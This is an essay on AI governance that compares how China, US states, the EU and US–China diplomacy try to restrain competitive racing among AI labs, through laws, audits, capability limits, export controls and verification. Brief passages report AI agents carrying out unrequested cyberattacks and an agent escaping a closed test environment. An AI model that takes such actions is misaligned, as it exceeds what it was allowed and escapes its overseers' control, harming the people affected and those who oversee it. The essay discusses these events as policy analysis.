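Beijing has had much less success in reducing involution, or ruinous competition, among its companies. The Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, has launched a formal campaign against it. According to Wang, the NDRC told local governments not to duplicate each other's investments and tightened approval for data centres. Officials also drafted a ban on selling below cost, encouraged industries to sign pledges of self-discipline and arranged a few mergers. Wang judges that none of this has produced meaningful results so far.

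Regulators have been more specific about online platforms. Since October 2025 they have been testing a list of 49 prohibited practices in hotel and restaurant services, according to Caixin's *To Save Its Economy, China Must Put an End to Self-Defeating Competition* (2026). But such a list suits an established business better than AI. A regulator can recognise when a platform manipulates its rules to hurt a restaurant, but has a harder time deciding whether an AI lab that cuts its prices is trying to ruin its competitors or has found a cheaper way to run its models.

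DeepSeek's price cut in May 2026 suggests that the campaign hasn't stopped the AI price war. Market forces have probably removed far more companies than officials have. According to a figure Wang cites, roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies dissolved or deregistered in two years. Lin puts the total number in China at only about 5,100, so most of the 80,000 were probably tiny or used AI mainly as a label.

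Official accounts of the problem also conflict. In August 2026, *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths* (2026), a story from China's state news agency carried by People's Daily Online, described provincial AI industries as "locally tailored but nationally coordinated". Less than two months later, the Party and the cabinet issued guidelines against blind investment and "swarm-like" rushes into high technology, which strongly suggests that the provinces were not coordinating well.

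The Express Tribune's *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* (2026) reports that the guidelines make officials answerable for major losses from blind investment. This may be the campaign's strongest measure because it affects careers. But under the same guidelines, officials are also supposed to carry out AI Plus in full and speed up the introduction of humanoid robots. An official who funds a robot factory can't know whether Beijing will later praise it as progress or punish it as blind investment. Some may fund nothing, as Zhang says happened when Xi's anti-corruption campaign made officials afraid of mistakes. Others may copy their neighbours because a shared failure is easier to excuse.

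### Why one deal is easier to stop than a crowd

The number of companies explains only part of the difference. To stop the Manus deal, the NDRC needed to control one company and could easily see whether it obeyed, while involution results from thousands of separate decisions. But the tutoring ban also affected a huge number of businesses in every province, and most of them closed.

Tutoring was easier to suppress than excess AI investment because Beijing wanted very little tutoring. An inspector could see whether a centre was teaching mathematics for profit. In AI, the leadership wants a lot of investment but not too much, and nobody can say in advance which of ten similar projects will be wasteful, so each province can truthfully claim to be following national policy.

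The enforcers' incentives also differ. The competition regulator and the CAC gained power and prestige by going after Alibaba and DiDi, which in Zhang's view is one reason the crackdown spread so quickly. But to restrain local investment, Beijing relies on local officials, who often made the investments themselves. If a mayor closes a weak AI company, the city loses jobs and tax revenue, while neighbouring cities benefit from having one less competitor. The same problem keeps AI labs racing, and Beijing has helped create it among local officials by rewarding them for growth.

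The solar industry shows how long such a problem can last. According to Sorensen's *China Says It Has Too Much Competition*, Chinese factories are on track to make five to eight times as many panels as projected domestic demand requires, and many companies sell at a loss or go bankrupt. Beijing has less reason to tolerate waste in solar power than in AI, because China already dominates the world market for panels.

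A limit on the most powerful AI models would be more like the tutoring ban than the campaign against involution. Perhaps ten Chinese companies can train a model near the frontier, and doing so takes many scarce chips and a lot of electricity. Beijing could forbid training runs above a certain size and inspect the few data centres capable of them, without having to judge which of several hundred local projects deserved to survive.

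Even then, officials would depend on the labs for much of their information. A lab could hide a large training run by splitting it into parts or moving it to a rented data centre abroad, just as Ant avoided banking rules by calling itself a technology company. Once the leadership had made its wishes clear, the risk of losing everything would deter many executives from trying this. But regulators would be much less effective if they suspected a problem while their superiors were still demanding faster progress.

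## What can restrain commercial race pressure in a democracy?

Democratic governments usually restrain companies by making it more expensive to hurry. Regulators can fine a careless lab under a safety law, courts can make it pay for harm, and auditors can reveal which tests it skipped. American labs have also begun asking for limits on their own work, as long as their rivals accept the same ones. So far, very few of these restraints are binding on American labs.

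### Why labs prefer a rule that covers everyone

Suppose two labs are about to release competing models, and each could spend another month on safety tests. If only one lab waits, it loses $1 billion of business to the other. If both wait, customers have no better alternative, so each lab loses only $100 million in sales from the delay. A law requiring both labs to wait therefore cuts the cost of waiting by 90%, even if neither lab cares any more about safety than before. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a minimum safety level similarly helped when it bound both teams but not when it bound only the leader.

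To restrain commercial race pressure, a law has to cover the rivals that would otherwise take a
complying lab's customers, require more than labs would do anyway, and make breaking it cost more than obeying it. Existing laws mostly fall short on the last two points.

### What the laws require

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have been a fairly strong law. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and developers would have had to test them and be able to shut them down. If a violation caused serious harm, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training. Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of their use, and that smaller ones might be just as dangerous. That criticism is reasonable for a law against misuse but less persuasive for one that would restrain race pressure,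 which is strongest among the few companies that build the largest models.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. Since January 2026, the law has required companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers.

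SB 53 lets each company decide most of what goes in its safety plan. A company can legally relax its safeguards because a rival has weaker ones, as long as it publishes the new plan and its reasons for the change. The law therefore makes it harder for a company to break its commitments secretly, but does little to stop it from weakening them openly.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law and cut the top fine to $3 million.

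The European Union's AI Act goes further than either state. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine developers and restrict their models. The Act's well-known delays apply to its separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. Those rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but that May negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products.

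The United States has no comparable federal law. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, although an executive order can't repeal those laws. In May 2026 the White House reportedly postponed a planned executive order on AI safety.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in September 2024 | None |
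| SB 53 (California) | In force and enforceable by the state's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force and enforceable by the Commission, though models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
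| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Postponed | Not yet applicable |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | None |

The American fines are tiny for a frontier lab. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The largest European fine for a company with that revenue would be about $2 billion, which could change a decision about a release date. But if a lab expects only a one-in-ten chance of the full fine, the expected cost is $200 million, less than the $1 billion a lab in the earlier example would lose by being the only one to wait.

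### Making labs pay for harm

With liability, nobody has to decide in advance which precautions a lab should take. Suppose a month of extra testing would cost a lab $500 million and cut the chance of a $100 billion accident by one percentage point. The testing is worth $1 billion to the public, so a lab that had to pay for all the damage would do it. But if the lab could pay only $40 billion before going bankrupt, the testing would save it just $400 million in expected damages, so the lab would release the model early. Liability therefore works best for harms a company can afford to pay for.

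Lawsuits can challenge decisions that companies make in a hurry. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. They alleged that OpenAI had cut short GPT-4o's safety testing to launch before Google's Gemini. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death, but it introduced parental controls the month after the lawsuit. Bad publicity alone might have led to the same change.

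Such cases take years, and victims have to show that the model caused the harm. The EU has made suing somewhat easier. Under a directive that its members must apply from 9 December 2026, people harmed by defective software no longer have to prove that its maker was negligent. The EU abandoned a separate proposed directive on AI liability in 2025. SB 53 gives victims no new right to sue.

### Disclosure and audits

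Disclosure can reduce race pressure if it shows labs that their rivals are being careful. Judging by the race models, disclosing capabilities is riskier because it shows labs who is ahead.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee their AI agents and how they divide their computing power. The oversight figures describe a lab's conduct. Rivals could also use the other two to judge how fast the lab is moving, which might alarm them.

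Disclosure also affects recruitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. After a few do so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Competition for staff would then give companies a reason to be careful, but the evidence is a chief executive's favorable account of his own company's strategy. This pressure also applies only to practices that researchers care about and can observe.

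Audits would let outsiders check what labs disclose. They are the main promise in the White House Accord, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the vice president presented it as proof that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them.

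The Accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published several after a meeting in early December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are each supposed to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, they should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

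A company could meet all these deadlines without delaying any model. Companies set their own standards, so they can set them low, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House is considering giving the Accord legal force, which could make it more important. Having auditors and monitoring teams already in place would then help.

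The companies also choose their own auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so she would gain from stricter requirements, but good evidence for her concern comes from an experiment by Esther Duflo and colleagues with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally, each plant picked and paid its own pollution auditor. In the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants polluted less. AI safety is harder to measure than pollution, which gives auditors even more room to favor the companies that hire them.

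Amodei wants auditors to work inside the labs. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, similar to what some bank supervisors have. The evaluators would examine how a lab trains its models as well as the finished product, and report incidents. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators. If its rivals don't do the same, Anthropic alone will bear the burden of outside scrutiny.

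### How competition law can protect a race

Labs could reduce race pressure by agreeing to slow down together, but such an agreement might be illegal. Since 1890, American law has prohibited agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and competitors who agree to release products later are restricting what customers can buy. Safety is a weak defence. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, a society of engineers defended its rule against competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings and bridges. The court replied that companies can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful, and that only Congress could make such an exception.

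There are good reasons for this strictness. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions better than the law required. The companies could have built cleaner cars, and competition might have made them do so. AI labs that discuss safety in private could likewise agree on the lowest standard that suits them all.

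Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption from antitrust law "a ruse". An exemption would be valuable to the leading labs, since a joint slowdown could also protect them from newcomers and let them keep prices high. But the risk of abuse depends on what the exemption allows. A narrow one could cover an agreement on testing before release, with officials present, while leaving price-fixing illegal. Congress made a limited exception of this kind for joint research in 1984, when Americans were worried about competition from Japan.

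Labs can also avoid the antitrust problem without an exemption. They may lobby together for a law, and if it passes, they can all obey it without a private agreement. Each lab can also adopt a limit, as long as it hasn't agreed with the others to do so. Individual pledges are legally safer than agreements, but easier to drop.

Merger law presents a similar trade-off. In several of the race models, having fewer labs slows the race, so a regulator worried only about speed might let two labs merge. But the merger would also give one group more control over AI, the concern OpenAI's founders had about Google. And with fewer labs to choose from, customers and staff would find it harder to leave a careless one.

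### A limit based on perplexity

Leaders of the main labs began calling for a slower pace in September 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued for one in an essay because AI had started to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He proposed that labs in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf agrees that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and argues against letting the industry regulate itself.

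In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the proposal more specific. He suggested industry-wide limits on AI development, with perplexity as a shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of eight is about as unsure of each next word as someone guessing the roll of an eight-sided die, so a lower score is better. Each lab would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its models.

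On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman endorsed shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, though they still credited competition with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

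Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but he argued that perplexity has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Perplexity describes a model only as it is after the first stage of training, when it learns to predict text. It doesn't capture what the model gains in the second stage, reinforcement learning, when it learns to solve problems and act as an assistant by practising and getting feedback. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) recounts Anthropic's warning that a limit would give labs a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Labs could also spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models.

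A limit on how well models predict text can miss large gains in capability. Lorica reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text, yet they scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. A limit that GPT-4o only just met would therefore have allowed o3 too. The limit would also reward companies for doing badly on the test. A lab could stop training a model to predict text early, then make up for it with reinforcement learning.

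Other measures also have problems. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) instead proposes limiting how much computing power a lab spends on making models more capable. Labs would then have a reason to relabel that work as safety research or product development, so the paper proposes counting doubtful cases as capability work. This would make cheating harder, but it could also count genuine safety research against a lab's limit.

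### Would rivals comply?

Labs have some good reasons to accept a shared limit. They would no longer have to choose between being cautious and keeping customers, and a serious accident at one lab could bring lawsuits and harsh regulation for all of them. OpenAI says that in September, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, it paused the training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". If that is true, the pause would have put it at less of a disadvantage if its rivals had stopped too.

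But a limit on capability wouldn't affect all labs equally. The leader would reach it first and have to wait, while a lab one month behind could keep improving until it caught up. If the wait lasted six months, the two labs would have equally capable models for about five of them, and the leader would lose its advantage. Labs that are behind therefore have a reason to support a limit, while the leader has a reason to want it set high or delayed. This makes it significant that Anthropic and OpenAI, which are both at or near the front, are asking for limits. But until someone proposes a specific number, neither company has agreed to give up anything in particular.

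A lab that has promised to buy hundreds of billions of dollars of computing power would also be under pressure to leave an agreement to slow down. It could sell more of its existing AI during the slowdown, but probably not enough to justify all that spending. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, calls the labs' agreement rare but sees other forces still pushing for faster development.

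For these reasons, a pledge without inspectors or penalties would probably hold only while the labs were roughly level and frightened by a recent accident. Amodei seems to recognise this, as his November essay outlines a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself and a slower pace overall. A law would also bind labs that never wanted to join the pledge.

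### Voters against campaign money

American voters would probably support such a law. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. But these answers don't show how many people would change their vote over AI or what they want the government to do. Someone worried about losing their job, for example, may have little interest in safety tests for frontier models.

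Opponents of regulation are fewer but better organised. Leading the Future, Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz's fund of more than $100 million, made Alex Bores its first target. Bores was the state legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, and he was running for Congress. Even if such a campaign fails, other legislators may decide that an AI safety bill isn't worth the trouble. The campaign also costs very little compared with what the industry spends on data centres.

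Industry money doesn't always prevent regulation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and Governors Newsom and Hochul both signed safety laws that parts of the industry opposed. AI companies also fund both sides of the debate. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Industry opposition seems to have weakened the state safety laws more than it has stopped them. A legislator can satisfy both worried voters and wealthy donors by passing a safety law with small penalties, such as a $1 million fine.

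### How these restraints compare with a party-state's

China generally moves faster than democracies to regulate AI. Its internet regulator finalised its rules for generative AI three months after proposing them, whereas the EU took more than five years from the first draft of the AI Act to gaining the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. But democratic officials can also move quickly when they already have the legal power. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop its limits on military use, though the American government has been slower to restrain labs for hurrying than to punish one for being too cautious.

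Beijing reversed Meta's purchase of Manus even though Manus had moved to Singapore. The EU can also regulate foreign labs, but only if they do business in Europe, and a lab that dislikes the rules can keep its product out. In one important respect, California's SB 53 reaches further than China's approval system, which exempts models that companies don't offer to the public. SB 53 requires large labs to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

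Neither system has a good record of keeping restraints in place. China eased its crackdown on internet companies within about two years, when the economy weakened. President Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than 15 months before Trump revoked it. A statute is usually harder to undo because a legislature has to vote again, but the EU postponed part of the AI Act before that part took effect. SB 53 is less than a year old, so it is too early to tell whether it will last.

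*Openness to challenge.* Anthropic sued the government and won on most of its claims in one court, which few Chinese companies would attempt. Labs can also sue to block safety rules, as Musk's xAI did in December 2025 when it challenged a California law that makes developers disclose information about their training data. A lawsuit can delay a good rule for years, but courts can also stop regulators from going too far, as Angela Zhang argues Chinese regulators often do. When a democratic government does too little, employees can leak documents and parents can sue, so the public may learn that a lab cut its safety tests short even if no official wanted to investigate.

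## Can one country slow down if the other does not?

A country that is ahead can slow down for a while and still be first, even if its rival does not slow down. How long it can do so depends on the size of its lead and on how easily its rival can copy its models. Opponents of American safety laws argue that restraint at home would give China the lead, because the laws don't bind Chinese labs, but that would happen only if the slowdown lasted too long.

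### The argument for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the case for racing before rejecting it. Its supporters assume that AGI is near, that it would bring dominance and that the other country is racing or soon will be. On these assumptions, both countries would be better off if neither raced, but each does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this misjudges two of the four outcomes:

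| What happens | Payoff to your country, according to supporters of racing | Revised payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 |
| Only your country races | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the other country races | 0 | 0 |

Only the order of the numbers is meant to matter. The payoff when both race is lower because racing makes AI more dangerous. For example, if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a stronger one replaces it. Safety tests are also of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when the tests reveal a problem. The payoff from racing alone is lower because a small lead might not let the winner dominate anyone, and a desperate rival could steal its models or sabotage its data centres.

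Rendall and colleagues add that a race could lead to war. A government that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage may be quick to attack in a crisis, even if its fears are wrong. They consider a crisis over Taiwan especially dangerous because Taiwanese factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips.

However, the revised payoffs alone don't show that a country should hold back. If its rival holds back, the country gets 3 whether it races or not. If its rival races, the country gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A country that couldn't influence its rival would therefore never do worse by racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that cooperation would bring further benefits, and that a country's restraint makes its rival less likely to race.

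Suppose there is a 20% chance that China holds back if the United States races. Racing is then worth 1.4 to the United States on average (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1). Restraint is worth more only if it raises the chance of Chinese restraint above about 47%. The payoffs are too rough to make that figure reliable, but the example shows that American restraint may need to change China's behaviour a lot to be worthwhile.

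### What would defeat each argument

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival were certain to race regardless. They consider such certainty unrealistic, since in 2025 they saw little government investment in frontier models and researchers still moved between countries. Rendall and colleagues, who also doubt that China is racing yet, point out that if the United States were fully committed to racing, it would probably not have kept loosening its chip controls.

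Some of this evidence has since weakened, because state investors now own part of DeepSeek and Beijing has reportedly discouraged leading AI researchers from travelling to the United States. The case for restraint would be much weaker if Beijing concentrated its best chips in one or two labs and kept going whatever Washington did. Even then, the case would fail only if a lead of a few months were decisive, because otherwise a country could slow down, finish second and recover.

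The case for racing would fail if the winner probably couldn't control its AI, or if the loser could reliably steal the winning model.

### When can a country spend its lead on safety?

Leopold Aschenbrenner treated the danger of uncontrolled AI as a reason to race. He wanted the United States to build a healthy lead and then "cash in" part of it by doing extra safety work at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan assumes both that China would let the United States pull ahead without attacking and that the American government would choose to use its lead for safety work. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence is aligned.

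Domestic competition can also deter a lab from pausing even when its country has enough of a lead to do so. Suppose the leading American lab is one month ahead of the American runner-up and seven months ahead of the best Chinese lab. If the leading lab alone pauses for three months, the runner-up overtakes it, but the United States still leads China by six months. If all the American labs pause for three months, the country's lead falls to four months and the labs stay in the same order. To use the country's lead for a pause, the government would need a rule that binds every American frontier lab, and it doesn't have one.

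The lead also has to be long enough for the safety work. Three months might be enough to finish a set of safety tests properly. If researchers needed three years to learn how to control a new kind of AI, a seven-month lead would be far too short.

### How copying shortens a lead

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, saves a developer much of the expensive research that went into the stronger model. In their joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an "industrial scale": DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu). The agencies said that the companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, that distillation was the core of their strategy, and that the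 Chinese government probably knew. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique but say that the companies broke the American labs' terms of use.

At least one detail in the advisory looks wrong. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than six months after R1. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for later versions, but GPT-5 can't explain the success of the original R1.

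Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Distillation is a standard technique, but that doesn't answer the complaint about terms of use. The article also reports that an unnamed American official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

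If distillation is the core of China's AI strategy, as American agencies say, that weakens the claim that China would overtake the United States during a slowdown or short pause by American labs. A lab that learns mainly from stronger models can catch up quickly but has trouble getting ahead, and it would soon have less to learn if American labs stopped releasing better models. If distillation is only one factor, Chinese labs could keep improving during an American pause, and pausing would be riskier.

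Open-weight models also shorten a lead, since any developer can build on them. Theft would shorten it more, because the thief would get the leading model itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, of which only the fifth would stop the most determined governments. They put AI companies at the second or third level and think the companies are very unlikely to reach the fourth with a few months' work. A government that planned to slow its labs down would therefore need to start protecting their models well beforehand.

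### Slowing the rival instead

Export controls let a government slow the other country's labs without slowing its own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count attempts to slow a competitor as part of racing. But the controls could also give American labs more time for safety work, if the labs chose to use it that way.

| Date | Main change in American controls | Effect on China's access |
|---|---|---|
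| October 2022 | Restrictions on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Restrictions extended to weaker chips that Nvidia had designed for China | Tighter |
| December 2024 | New limits on advanced memory chips and more chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| January–May 2025 | Biden issues worldwide licensing rules, and Trump withdraws them | Little lasting change |
| April–summer 2025 | Trump restricts Nvidia's H20 chip, then allows sales again | Tighter, then looser |
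| December 2025 | Trump approves sales of the more powerful H200 for a 25% fee | Looser |
| November 2026 | New licences for chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | Tighter |

The latest rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it covers data centres providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned. The Associated Press reports that foreign data centres serving Chinese companies must identify their end users.

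The controls have almost certainly limited Chinese computing power. Chinese companies would have little reason to rent American chips in Malaysia, or to smuggle them, if they could buy enough good ones at home. But by 2026 part of the shortage was Beijing's own choice. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was ordering few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, which he thought were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

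The controls also seem to have increased Chinese state investment. China's national chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. It was already growing before the controls, but its largest increase came after them. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American restrictions and Chinese retaliation keep escalating, possibly even over Taiwan. The fund's growth supports the milder conclusion that the controls gave Beijing another reason to pay for an industry it already wanted.

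The controls therefore probably make China weaker in AI for some years and more self-sufficient later. That could be a good trade if American labs used those years to make their systems safer, but the controls don't require them to.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Fudan University (2026) credits Trump's visit to Beijing in May with helping to move the two governments toward a more practical dialogue on AI. In September, Trump hosted Xi at the White House. The two governments set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

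The two governments differed even on what to call the dialogue. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue". This disagreement is trivial, but it is a reason not to rely on one government's summary of a more important agreement.

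On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he said the agreement covered any "major military operation", which is much narrower. AsiaOne's story gives only his account.

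None of this limits how quickly either country develops AI. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow down. The governments hadn't said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the governments also left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

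Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he opposed global AI rules, while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi may be sincere, but a country that is behind gives up less by agreeing to a slowdown, so his call for coordination is weak evidence that China would slow down if it were ahead.

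Sharing safety methods could still help. Rendall and colleagues argue that no country gains if its rival loses control of an AI, so even competitors have a reason to share what they learn. During the Cold War, for example, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A country that shares safety methods keeps most of its lead, as long as they don't also help the rival build stronger models.

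### How each side could check the other

Under an agreement to slow down, each country would need ways to verify that the other was complying. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Inspectors could count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use. But as algorithms improve, developers can do more with the same chips, so the two countries would have to keep tightening any limit on computing power.

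To trust the United States, China would have to trust several private labs, each with a commercial reason to cheat, and the cloud companies that serve them. An American president also can't promise that Congress will pass the necessary law, that the courts will uphold it or that the next president will enforce it. But leaks, lawsuits and stock-market disclosures make it hard for American companies to keep secrets.

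Beijing could probably order all its frontier labs to stop within days, and most would obey. But American officials would struggle to find out whether Beijing had secretly ordered one lab to continue, because Chinese courts and newspapers would be unlikely to reveal it. Cheating in China would most likely involve a company following such an order, whereas in the United States it would most likely involve a company defying the government. The American government could also cheat through a classified programme, and Chinese labs could deceive Beijing, but these seem like smaller problems.

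Close inspection would be risky because an inspector who examined a model might learn how to copy it. American labs that accuse Chinese companies of distillation would be unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors. Counting chips would reveal less about the models. The end-user records that the November rule requires might help, but they track American chips, so they will cover less of China's computing as it switches to its own.

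Inspectors don't have to be perfect if they can catch a violation before it gives the violator a decisive lead. Suppose two equally advanced countries agree to stop, and one secretly continues. If inspectors discover this after three months and the honest country needs another month to restart, it ends up about four months behind. A government might accept that risk if it expects to catch up, but not if it thinks a four-month lead would be decisive.

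The honest country would also need a way to punish the violation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find few concrete proposals for this and suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point. But the Trump administration has held off blacklisting Chinese AI companies to avoid friction with Beijing, so Chinese leaders might doubt that it would impose such sanctions.
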